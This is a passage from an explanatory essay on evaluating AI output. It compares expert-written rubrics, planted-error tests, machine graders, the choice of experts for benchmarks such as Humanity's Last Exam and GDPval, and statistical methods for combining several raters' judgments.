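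Some of the drift was useful. A dietitian who saw an answer recommend the paleo diet and carb cycling added a rule against both. In other cases, people may just have been copying the answers they saw. One answer opened by saying whether the cereal was a good choice, and a dietitian then made that a requirement. The models copied most, writing criteria about what the answers contained but none about what was wrong or missing. Their criteria also sometimes contradicted the experts'. One required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term.

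Szymanski and colleagues recommend having experts write their criteria before they see any outputs, and then review some outputs if the budget allows. That seems sensible, but they did not test whether any group's criteria lead to better grading. They had only five people of each kind per field. They also used models from 2024 with minimal instructions, so current models may write better criteria.

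### A checklist built from scientists' complaints

Experts can also develop criteria by starting from particular mistakes, much as the interviews with neonatal nurses started from particular infants. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), two NASA scientists asked an AI system 68 questions about papers they had written and noted what was wrong with each answer. They and a model developer then labeled the faults. They produced 49 labels, of which 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. For example, a scientist and the developer both saw that an answer about testing a microphone array was incomplete, but only the scientist saw that it also had a problem with the sequence of tests.

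The whole team, including a third scientist, grouped the labels into a schema. Ten other NASA scientists with 10 to 45 years of experience then tried it out. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first criticized the answers aloud without help, then worked through a checklist of 34 questions based on the schema. The final version has 20 error patterns in seven categories. The table shows how many of the ten scientists noticed some of these errors.

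| Error in the answer | Noticed unaided | Noticed with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstands the question | 8 | 1 |
| Is too wordy | 8 | 0 |
| Leaves out important references | 2 | 3 |
| Invents page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invents details of a citation | 1 | 8 |

The second column seems to count only new discoveries, since all ten scientists had already noticed misunderstandings of their papers. The count of eight for invented citations may be too high, because the text names only five scientists who found them with the checklist. Either way, most of the scientists had not been checking citations. One noticed a mistake without the checklist because it was in the scientist's own name.

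Looking up a citation takes no expertise in aeronautics, so a generalist with the same checklist could probably do it. Other checklist entries would help a generalist much less. For example, one answer said that a diffractive optic works through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. A scientist objected that it works through diffraction, as its name implies. A rater with a checklist entry for false technical statements would still need to know that this statement is false.

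That category was not on the checklist during the test. Three scientists found invented technical content unaided, three found false claims about the wider field, and two found invented equations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues added all three categories afterwards. A team that used the checklist instead of free criticism might never have discovered them.

The study had no group that reread the answers without the checklist, so some of the newly found errors may come from rereading alone. Nobody counted false alarms, and the scientists found 34 questions tiring. The AI system used a small, older model, so the mix of errors is probably out of date.

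### Planting errors to test a rubric

An answer can meet every criterion in a rubric and still contain a dangerous mistake. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often this happens in three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench:

1. A language model answers a question from the benchmark.
2. Two other models decide which of 13 kinds of error could apply to the answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis of an emergency.
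3. Another model plants one of these errors without using the rubric, and changes as little else as possible.
4. A program and a further model check that the error is there and could affect the patient's care.
5. The benchmark's machine grader scores the original and the altered answer separately against the same rubric.

If the rubric covers the error, the altered answer should score lower. Farrow and colleagues summarize the results as follows:

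discrimination = share of pairs where the score falls + ½ × share of pairs where it stays the same

A perfect rubric and grader would get 1, and random scoring would get 0.5. A result of 0.6 could mean that out of 100 pairs, the score fell in 40, stayed the same in 40 and rose in 20. HealthBench got 0.599, the best of the three benchmarks. Because no change was the most common outcome, the grader must have given the answer with the planted error the same score or a higher one in at least about 60% of the HealthBench pairs.

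Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment, so some of the errors may have been harmless. The reviewers unanimously said that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, such as a blood pressure target, would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the benchmarks were among the worst at detecting those two types.

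When Farrow and colleagues tried two other graders on some of the HealthBench pairs, the most common outcome was still no change, so the grader was not the main problem. A physician writing a criterion thinks of what a good answer should include and which mistakes are likely. If the AI adds a wrong dose that the physician never thought of, the error breaks no criterion. HealthBench criteria written for a particular question did better than general ones (0.61 against 0.54), but only when they mentioned the fact altered by the error.

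Adding the 13 error types to the rubric helped the grader catch some of them. It then caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended.

Checking each claim against a web search helped too. In 380 pairs with tied rubric scores, the search-based checker flagged the planted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

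### Why machine graders overlook what is missing

Unlike a wrong dose, an omitted fact doesn't appear on the page. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies both kinds of error in notes of the kind that "AI scribes" write from recordings of medical consultations. The researchers removed one fact, such as a drug allergy, from each of 293 notes and added or altered one in each of 202 others. They then asked machine graders to compare the notes with the transcripts.

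The usual measure here is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the grader rates a randomly chosen faulty text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best of eight simple grader designs scored 0.811 on wrong statements and 0.575 on omissions.

Those two figures come from different texts. The first is based on 300 clinical texts that physicians had labeled, with no transcript to check against. But the gap also appears within the researchers' own set. When the eight designs scored a faulty note and its correct version, they ranked the pair correctly 79 to 94% of the time when the fault was an added or altered fact, and 50 to 63% when it was an omission, counting ties as half correct. Fox works at Composo, whose own grader was among those tested and did no better, with 88.6% for added or altered facts and 51.8% for omissions.

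Telling the grader to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. Without the instruction, one grader design flagged 9.6% of notes with an omission and 8.9% of complete notes. When told to check completeness, it flagged 40.3% and 31.8%. Its ability to distinguish the two, measured by d′ from signal detection theory, rose only from about 0.04 to 0.23.

Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves nothing for the grader to point to. It helped to change the procedure so that a model first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one is in the note. An automatic search for better instructions produced the same approach.

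| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Both steps in one set of instructions, with more room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Physicians may not be much better at finding omissions, but they don't seem to have the same imbalance between omissions and factual errors. The paper cites a study of AI-drafted patient messages by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians caught a quarter to a third of omissions and about the same share of factual errors.

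It is also unclear what counts as an omission. When the researchers audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for public datasets, every note differed materially from its transcript, and missing facts were the most common problem. Some of those facts were surely left out by mistake. But good clinicians also leave things out deliberately, and a list of every fact in the conversation doesn't show which ones the next doctor doesn't need.

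### Rules that nobody in the clinic wrote down

Some of what a reviewer needs to know is specific to one hospital. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied replies to patients that a language model had drafted at Stanford. They listed 59 types of error for a machine grader to use, and a physician reviewed 100 of the drafts with the same list.

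| Drafts with this kind of error | Machine grader | Grader shown past replies | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 43 | 36 | 57 |
| Clinical reasoning | 43 | 36 | 54 |
| Communication and readability | 37 | 32 | 16 |
| Privacy and security | 4 | 7 | 0 |

The physician flagged many more violations of the clinic's workflow than the grader did, though the paper gives no count. The grader had a definition of this kind of error but lacked information about the workflows themselves. Chen and colleagues point out that staff sometimes don't write these down, even for each other.

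The team partly solved this problem by showing the grader up to five earlier replies to similar messages from the same department. The grader's list of errors then matched the physician's exactly for 50% of drafts, up from 33%. Recall of individual errors rose from 29% to 58%, and precision from 23% to 44%. The earlier replies evidently contained some knowledge that the definitions lacked. The grader still missed some workflow violations, even when the earlier replies showed how the clinic worked.

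The disagreement about communication is harder to interpret. The grader often called instructions ambiguous or conflicting, but Chen and colleagues say that many of these messages were straightforward. That was a physician's judgment, and a physician can fill in gaps without noticing. No patient read the messages, so some of the "false alarms" could be real problems. The physician's labels were also the only reference standard, and the paper appears to describe just one reviewer.

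### Telling a grader which inferences are fair

Written rules have worked better at stopping machine graders from flagging things that clinicians accept. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a team at the company Augnito had a grader check notes that a language model had written from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. The grader's first instructions were to mark a claim as a hallucination if nobody had explicitly made it in the conversation. It marked 35.2% of claims on average, while human reviewers marked 10.4%.

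The team then wrote down how clinicians decide what a note may reasonably say:

- A medical term can replace the patient's own words, such as "postprandial pain" for pain after eating.
- A brand name and a generic name for the same drug are equivalent.
- A note can include a diagnosis that the doctor never named, if the symptoms and history support it.
- Standard phrases for normal findings are acceptable if they fit the overall picture.
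- A drug, dose or test with no basis in the conversation is still a hallucination.

With these rules, the grader marked 9.1% of claims, 1.3 percentage points fewer than the human reviewers. The team also gave it medical reference sources, so the rules may not be the only reason the two rates were close.

Similar rates don't show that the grader and the reviewers marked the same things, just as they don't for radiologists and radiographers reading mammograms. *Beyond Literal Summarization* doesn't report recall or precision.

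One published example also suggests that the new rules may be too lenient. The grader accepted the phrase "Alert, in no acute distress" on the grounds that the patient's vital signs were normal, but the transcript doesn't mention any vital signs. A grader that accepts standard phrases for normal findings could easily miss invented examinations. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial AI scribes described a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations.

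### What could be written down and what could not

A written scale helped considerably in judging how serious an omission is. When two models graded the importance of clinical details without a scale, their kappa was 0.18. Two models using the scale that Fox and colleagues wrote reached 0.66, though the models and the details were different, so the increase can't all be attributed to the scale. An outside clinician also used the scale to grade 12 findings from a companion study. Nine of the grades matched the study's, and the other three were one grade away.

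Experts' accounts of how they judge business ideas were much less useful. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. With information about an expert's background, the model gave exactly the same score as the expert 29% of the time on average. Adding the expert's own description of their criteria lowered the average to 26% and made the match worse for seven of the nine experts. Training the model on some of the expert's past scores, without any description, gave 33%.

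The experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalizing. They also weren't very consistent. When they rescored some proposals three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though the rest moved by one point. That sample may have been as small as eight scores, since all the reported percentages are multiples of one-eighth. A larger model might also have made better use of the descriptions. Still, the results varied with what the experts were judging. Across the tests that used only background information, the model matched about 36% of their scores for technical validity, which it could assess from the proposal, but only 4% for innovativeness.

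Expert judgments transferred best when the expert could say in advance what to look for and a rater without the expert's training could check it. These conditions held for sugar limits, citations and equivalent drug names, and to some extent for severity, but not for a planted error that no physician had predicted, an unwritten clinic routine or the novelty of a business idea. A longer rubric won't solve this if its authors still can't foresee the error. Practitioners therefore need to keep reading some of the answers that passed, without using the rubric, and add a criterion whenever they find a mistake that someone else could learn to check for.

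## How AI benchmark builders choose their experts

A company that builds a benchmark may need hundreds of experts it has never met, so it needs a quick way to screen them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, chose experts mainly by academic credentials, while GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, chose them mainly by years in the job. A study of AI-written articles took a different approach and found that the best judges were people who often used chatbots.

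### Academic credentials: Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, wanted an exam that the AI models of the time could not pass. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), they recruited nearly 1,000 question writers, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, and offered a $500,000 prize pool. They first tested each question on several leading models and kept only those the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then read them, and the finished exam has 2,500 questions.

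The organizers chose reviewers for their expertise but gave them only three to five minutes for each question. Reviewers didn't have to check the author's whole solution if that would take more than five minutes, and could concentrate on whether the question met the guidelines.

That was a particular problem because testing questions on models first favors questions with wrong answers. If an author writes down the wrong answer, a model that solves the problem correctly appears to fail, and the question goes forward. Suppose 3% of the submitted questions had wrong answers and all of them got past the models. About 19% of all attempts got past the models, so questions with wrong answers would make up 3/19, or about 16%, of those that reached the reviewers. Even careful authors could therefore produce a high error rate, although the 16% is a rough figure because some authors probably tried the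 same question several times.

In 2025, the research lab FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the lab combined human review with AI-based analysis, then released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The organizers' own checks gave lower figures:

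| Check | Questions covered | Share in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% |
| Organizers, if one reviewer's objection is enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% |
| Organizers, after several reviewers had considered the question | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% |
| Organizers' audit | Whole public exam | 15.4% |

For the audit in the last row, the organizers had students at leading American universities solve a sample of questions in full. The students had fewer credentials than the original reviewers but far more time, and they raised many objections.

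Phan and colleagues argue that one reviewer's objection isn't enough to show that a question is flawed. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence for the answer that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. This is a fair point, and it explains much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. But several reviewers can agree on a wrong answer, and 18% is still a large share of the questions.

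They also say that some questions draw on what contributors learned by trial and error in their own research, which a literature search can't easily confirm. Practitioners are supposed to add this kind of knowledge, but an answer based on unpublished experience looks like a mistake to anyone without that experience. To tell the two apart, a team would need a second person who has done the same work.

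One of the later corrections, to a question about speculative decoding, shows how hard this can be. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose the next words, which the main model then accepts or rejects. The question was how often the main model should accept the proposals if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips run the two calculations slightly differently and the results don't quite match. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, which follows from the formula. An engineer who had run this check on real hardware might well defend the original answer.

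### Correcting the exam

The organizers invited the public to report serious errors through a bug bounty, which ended on March 21, 2025, according to Scale AI. They later announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they can keep revising.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside effort, from a team at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and in-house experts then decided whether the question was sound. If a question looked fixable, two independent expert teams proposed repairs, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved.

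Many of the revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so we can't conclude that almost three-quarters of the exam was broken. The published results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on the whole exam (both figures exclude questions with images). If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of the exam. The same calculation also gives 26% for four of the other six models in the table. Some of these changes only fixed notation, but the unresolved questions presumably contain more errors.

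By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the corrected questions and only about 40% on the rest. The original filter may explain the gap, because it let in easy questions if their answers were wrong. The corrections may also lean towards the models' answers, because models helped to identify the suspect questions and proposed some of the repairs. The higher scores therefore can't prove that the corrections are right.

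The number of errors Zhai and colleagues found also depended on the experts they had. Among the questions that didn't pass the first check, they judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers undecided. They tagged each unresolved question with the kind of specialist who might settle it, which is a more precise way to recruit than asking for a doctorate.

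### Years in the job: GDPval

OpenAI wanted GDPval to use tasks from people's actual jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, journalism and industrial engineering. Most take a professional several hours and produce something a client or manager could use, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design file.

Contributors needed at least four years' experience in the occupation, and on average they had 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz after training. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants.

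OpenAI also looked for experts with promotions and management responsibilities. This may have excluded some of the best practitioners, since an engineer who turned down promotion may do more engineering than one who manages ten others. But managers spend much of their time checking other people's work, which is close to what a rater does.

After selecting contributors, OpenAI promoted them based on performance. Its researchers read all the early tasks and trained contributors whose tasks were consistently good to be reviewers. The best reviewers became lead reviewers. Performance is a better test than seniority, although someone who writes good tasks may not be as good at finding faults in other people's.

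Every task had at least three human reviews. A generalist first checked that the task followed the project's rules, which required no knowledge of the job and left the rest to more expensive reviewers. Someone from the occupation then checked that the task was realistic and that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. A third reviewer worked with the task's author on revisions.

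For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by AI models and a human professional. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself.

Graders scored each comparison 1 if the model's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's was better. Agreement between two graders, defined as 1 minus the difference between their scores, averaged 71%. It would average 50% if graders chose at random between a win and a loss, and 56% if they chose at random among a win, a tie and a loss. Correcting for chance gives something like a kappa of 0.42 or 0.35, respectively, similar to the physicians who graded HealthBench, so the professionals evidently did not agree much about which work was better despite their fourteen years of experience.

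The graders' preferences also reflected more than accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and was particularly strong on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. A team that needs to catch wrong figures in a financial report should ask graders about the figures separately.

OpenAI had other professionals review some of the cases GPT-5 had lost. They called about 3% of its failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about 26% bad. In about 23%, they disagreed with the first grader and thought GPT-5's work was better. Most of the remaining work was usable but weaker than the human's. A head-to-head comparison counts all of these as losses, whether the work was dangerous or only slightly less helpful.

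GDPval also leaves out much of what people learn on the job. It excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or involve talking to other people. Its instructions supply the full context, whereas employees often have to work out what to do and where to find the information. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Experienced graders might have been most useful on work like this, because they would know what a sensible person in the job would ask or assume.

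The published scores date from October 2025 and cover models that newer ones have long since replaced, so they are a poor measure of what AI can do now. The method can stay useful for longer, because if models routinely beat the human work, OpenAI can compare them with a stronger model's work instead.

### Knowing the model's habits

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) studied the ability to recognize AI-written text, a skill that no degree or job title certifies. They hired people to read 300 English nonfiction articles, decide whether a person or an AI had written each one, and explain why. The AI-written articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro.

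The majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong on only one article. People who rarely used chatbots did little better than guessing. They identified about 57% of the AI-written articles, but they also thought AI had written about half of the human ones.

The error rate of one in 300 is the group's, not each member's. If five people each misjudge 7% of articles and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on about one article in 300. Someone who judges 93% of articles correctly is still very good at this.

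The frequent users had no special training and got no feedback during the study. They had probably already taught themselves to recognize chatbot writing, because each time they asked a chatbot for text, they saw an example they knew it had written. This is close to the long practice with clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs. However, chatbot use was not randomly assigned, so the frequent users may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

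They relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler features of the writing, and they remained accurate when the researchers paraphrased the AI text or tried to make it sound more human. All three models are now old, and a developer can remove a telltale word in the next release. People who use newer models every day may learn to recognize those models' patterns just as quickly, but the 2025 result can't establish that they have.

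More importantly, these people know how a model writes, which is different from knowing a subject. An AI-written article about kidney disease may be more accurate than a human-written one, and someone could classify both correctly without noticing any errors in either.

Knowing which errors a model tends to make could still help people find them. Most of the NASA scientists who tried the error checklist had not thought to check whether the AI had invented its citations, and a regular chatbot user might have checked that first. A test with planted errors could show whether this knowledge helps. Ideally it would include people who know both the subject and the model, since they may find more errors than people who know only one.

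### The market for raters

At least some companies have moved away from hiring generalists. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off at least 500 people who helped train its chatbot, Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cites Business Insider. The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) reports that this was a third of the company's data annotation team. The cuts fell mainly on generalists. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes the company's announcement that it would immediately increase its team of specialists tenfold, in fields including finance, medicine and safety.

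The expansion may not have lasted. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reported in June that xAI had paused hiring specialists for Grok. In any case, a company's hiring plans are weak evidence about who catches more errors. xAI may have wanted specialists to write difficult training examples, which generalists couldn't do even if they checked other people's examples carefully.

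Specialists cost more per hour and often take longer on each item, as the professional translators in the Yandex studies did. GDPval's graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they assessed a task. OpenAI values that time at $86, or about $47 an hour. It based the estimate on median American wages from 2024 but says people this experienced probably cost more.

OpenAI collected nine comparisons per model for each of the 220 tasks. At $86 per comparison, that would come to about $170,000 per model. Graders probably got faster on tasks they had seen before, so the true figure may be lower.

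### Credentials or an entry test

The best argument for credentials is that they are easy to verify. A recruiter can look up a doctor's licence in a public register in minutes, and someone else has already paid for the years of training and examinations. A licence also brings some legal accountability. A doctor who approves dangerous advice for a patient can face a regulator or a lawsuit, while a crowdworker risks only losing the job. This accountability is probably weaker when the doctor is grading anonymous chatbot answers for a developer and has no patient.

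Credentials may also be the best available sign that someone knows about rare cases. Suppose that one answer in 200 involves a particular uncommon disease. An entry test made of 40 randomly chosen answers has only an 18% chance of including even one such case:

1 − (199/200)⁴⁰ = 0.18

A specialist has usually studied a rare disease in training, even if she has never seen a patient with it. A recruiter could add rare cases to the test, but would need a specialist to choose them.

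A licence or doctorate doesn't measure how well someone finds errors in AI output. Burgman found in workshops that higher status predicts accuracy poorly among people who are already qualified. Humanity's Last Exam shows that credentials can't compensate for a review that is too short.

An entry test with planted errors directly measures how well applicants catch them. Applicants read realistic AI output, only some of which contains errors, and the recruiter calculates their recall and precision. The test can admit good raters with no formal qualifications, such as an experienced care worker, and exclude a professor who reads carelessly.

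However, a short test measures an applicant's skill imprecisely. If one applicant would find 75% of errors in the long run and another would find 60%, the weaker one has about a one in five chance of matching or beating the stronger one on a test with 20 planted errors, and about a 1% chance on a test with 100. Testing 100 items is practical if each is a short medical answer that takes three minutes to read. For work like GDPval's, where a review takes nearly two hours, even 20 items would take more than 36 hours and cost about $1,700 per applicant. If only one applicant in ten passed, each new recruit would cost about $17,000 in testing alone.

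For long tasks, it makes sense to shortlist people by credentials or experience and test only them, much as the Yandex team did when it hired professional translators. If the work is short and carries little legal risk, a recruiter can let anyone take the test.

Applicants may also try harder on a test than they do later in routine work, and they may share the questions with friends. Mixing new planted errors into the regular work addresses both problems and shows when a good rater has become tired or careless. People can only plant errors they think of, so it helps to reuse real mistakes that practitioners caught in earlier AI output, especially ones that the rubric and the machine grader missed.

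## How to combine and weight judgments from different raters

Planted errors can show how many mistakes each rater catches alone, but many teams have several people review the same output and must then combine their flags into one result. The best way to combine them depends on what the result is for. A hospital about to send patients a chatbot's advice wants to find as many errors as possible so it can fix them. A developer comparing two AI models wants a fair overall score, and can tolerate missed errors if the raters miss a similar share from both models.

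### Three raters and 100 errors

An example with invented numbers shows how much the method matters. Suppose a batch of AI output contains 100 errors. Fifty are factual, 30 concern workflow (how a particular workplace does things) and 20 concern wording. Each kind of rater has a different chance of catching each type:

| Type of error | Credentialed expert | Practitioner | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
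| Factual (50) | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Workflow (30) | 30% | 80% | 10% |
| Wording (20) | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Errors found working alone | 50 | 50 | 27 |

An entry test that reported only total recall would rate the expert and the practitioner as equals, but they are not interchangeable. If raters find errors independently, the chance that at least one of three finds a given error is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

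For a workflow error and a panel with one rater of each kind, that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 87%, or about 26 of the 30. The same calculation for other panels gives:

| Panel | Factual | Workflow | Wording | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 45.5 | 15.3 | 10.2 | 71.0 |
| Expert and practitioner | 41.0 | 25.8 | 10.2 | 77.0 |
| Three experts | 48.7 | 19.7 | 13.1 | 81.5 |
| One of each | 42.8 | 26.2 | 17.1 | 86.1 |
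| Two experts and a practitioner | 47.3 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 87.5 |

A second expert catches 21 errors beyond the first expert's 50, while a practitioner catches 27. The last row shows that a second expert adds slightly more than a generalist does, so a panel doesn't necessarily need one of each type of rater. But the generalist is usually much cheaper, and the ranking of those two panels depends on the assumption of independence.

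These totals count every flag. Many teams use a majority vote instead, which counts an error only if at least two of the three raters flag it. The mixed panel then keeps only 36 of the 100 errors, fewer than the expert or the practitioner finds alone. It keeps about 9 of the 30 workflow errors, compared with 26 if every flag counts. Only the practitioner had flagged 15 of the 17 workflow errors lost. Three experts keep 50 errors under a majority vote, so the more uniform panel looks better even though it finds fewer errors when every flag counts.

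### False alarms and the cost of checking

Counting every flag also includes every false alarm. Suppose the output has 1,000 passages, 100 of which contain one error each, and every rater wrongly flags 5% of the 900 error-free passages.

| Method | Errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| One of each, every flag counts | 86 | 128 | 40% |
| One of each, majority vote | 36 | 7 | 85% |

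Someone has to check those flags before anyone acts on them. Checking a flag is worth the money if:

chance that the flag is right × cost of missing the error > cost of checking

At 40% precision and $10 per check, checking pays if a missed error would cost more than $25. That is true of a wrong drug dose but probably not of a clumsy sentence.

The 40% is an average, and a team can do better if raters name the type of problem. If each rater's false alarms are spread evenly over the three types, a workflow flag raised only by the practitioner is right 53% of the time, compared with 11% for the expert and 3% for the generalist. A team on a tight budget could check the practitioner's lone workflow flags and skip the generalist's, which isn't possible with a majority vote.

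The choice of checker matters because someone who doesn't know a workflow's unwritten rules may reject a correct flag, wasting the money the team spent to find the error. In the Stanford study of drafted messages to patients, some workflow rules were known only to staff.

### Why a fair score needs a different rule

Counting every flag is a poor way to compare models. The count rises with the number of raters, so a model checked by three people will look worse than an identical model checked by two. One person who objects to everything can also dominate the total. Averaging the raters' scores or taking a vote limits both problems.

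Neither settles how much each type of error should count. Suppose model X makes 60 factual errors and 20 workflow errors, and model Y makes 20 factual errors and 60 workflow errors. At the detection rates above, an expert will find 48 errors in X and 32 in Y, and so prefer Y. A practitioner will find 40 in X and 56 in Y, and so prefer X. Averaging the two raters' counts gives 44 errors for each model, but adding a second expert to the panel puts Y ahead.

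The mix of raters on the panel has therefore determined how much workflow errors count, perhaps without anyone intending it. A team can partly correct for this if it knows what share of each type of error its raters catch. For example, if experts catch 30% of workflow errors and each finds 6 in model X, the true number is probably about 20. After allowing for false alarms, the team can estimate the number of errors of each type this way and then choose openly how much weight to give each type.

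### Raters who miss the same errors

The totals for each panel assumed that raters miss errors independently of one another. That is unlikely for people with the same training. If the three experts all find the same errors, the second and third add nothing, and the panel finds 50 errors rather than 81.5.

A mixed panel loses less when its raters find the same errors. Suppose the weaker raters find only errors that the strongest rater for each error type has already found. The panel with one of each still finds 35 factual errors, 24 workflow errors and 14 wording errors, or 73 in all, while two experts and a practitioner find 65. The case for a mixed panel is therefore stronger than it appears from the gap of about five errors between 81.5 and 86.1, and the generalist becomes more useful than the second expert.

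Machine graders show how large the overlap can be. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten graders choose the better of two answers. They built the ten from five small open models, each with two sets of instructions. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.21, and a standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent graders:

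effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Ten graders provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between them was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. Using graders from three different companies added little independent evidence.

Adding weaker models that make different errors can improve a panel, but not always enough to make up for their lower accuracy. The errors of the most advanced models and the small open ones had an average correlation of just 0.07. Adding five small models to six advanced ones doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was right 93.3% of the time. On a second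 dataset, about safety, the large mixed panel did best.

Overlap also makes scores look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference when they treated every vote as separate evidence, but not once they allowed for several graders voting on the same item. If three raters each grade the same 100 answers, the team has 100 answers' worth of evidence about the model, not 300.

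### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to tell them apart when nobody knows the right answers. Their problem was patient records, where several doctors might take the same patient's history and write down different things. Applied to error flags, the method works like this:

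1. Guess how likely each answer is to contain an error, for example from the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Treat those guesses as provisionally true, and estimate each rater's recall and false-alarm rate from them.
3. Use the estimated rates to recalculate the chance that each answer contains an error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a worked example of step 3 that translates easily into error flags. Suppose 20% of answers contain an error, and the three raters have these rates:

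| Rater | Flags this share of errors | Flags this share of sound answers | Verdict on one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Flags it |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Flags it |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Passes it |

The method multiplies the starting chance by the chance of each verdict, once on the assumption that the answer contains an error and once on the assumption that it doesn't:

- Error: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
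- No error: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The chance of an error is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three raters flagged the answer. This is partly because errors are uncommon here. Even if half of all answers contained one, the chance would be 34%, so the two raters would still probably be wrong.

The method gives no weight to a rater whose flags are unrelated to the truth, and corrects for one who is consistently too strict. Passonneau and Carpenter used it on crowdworkers' judgments of which sense a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 people per sentence. It produced confident labels for most sentences, at less than half the cost of trained annotators. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of whom gave wrong answers on purpose. With three raters per item, the method recovered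 88% of the correct labels, compared with 81% for a majority vote. When mediocre raters replaced those two, the advantage shrank to 3 to 3.5 percentage points.

### How the method can punish a lone rater who is right

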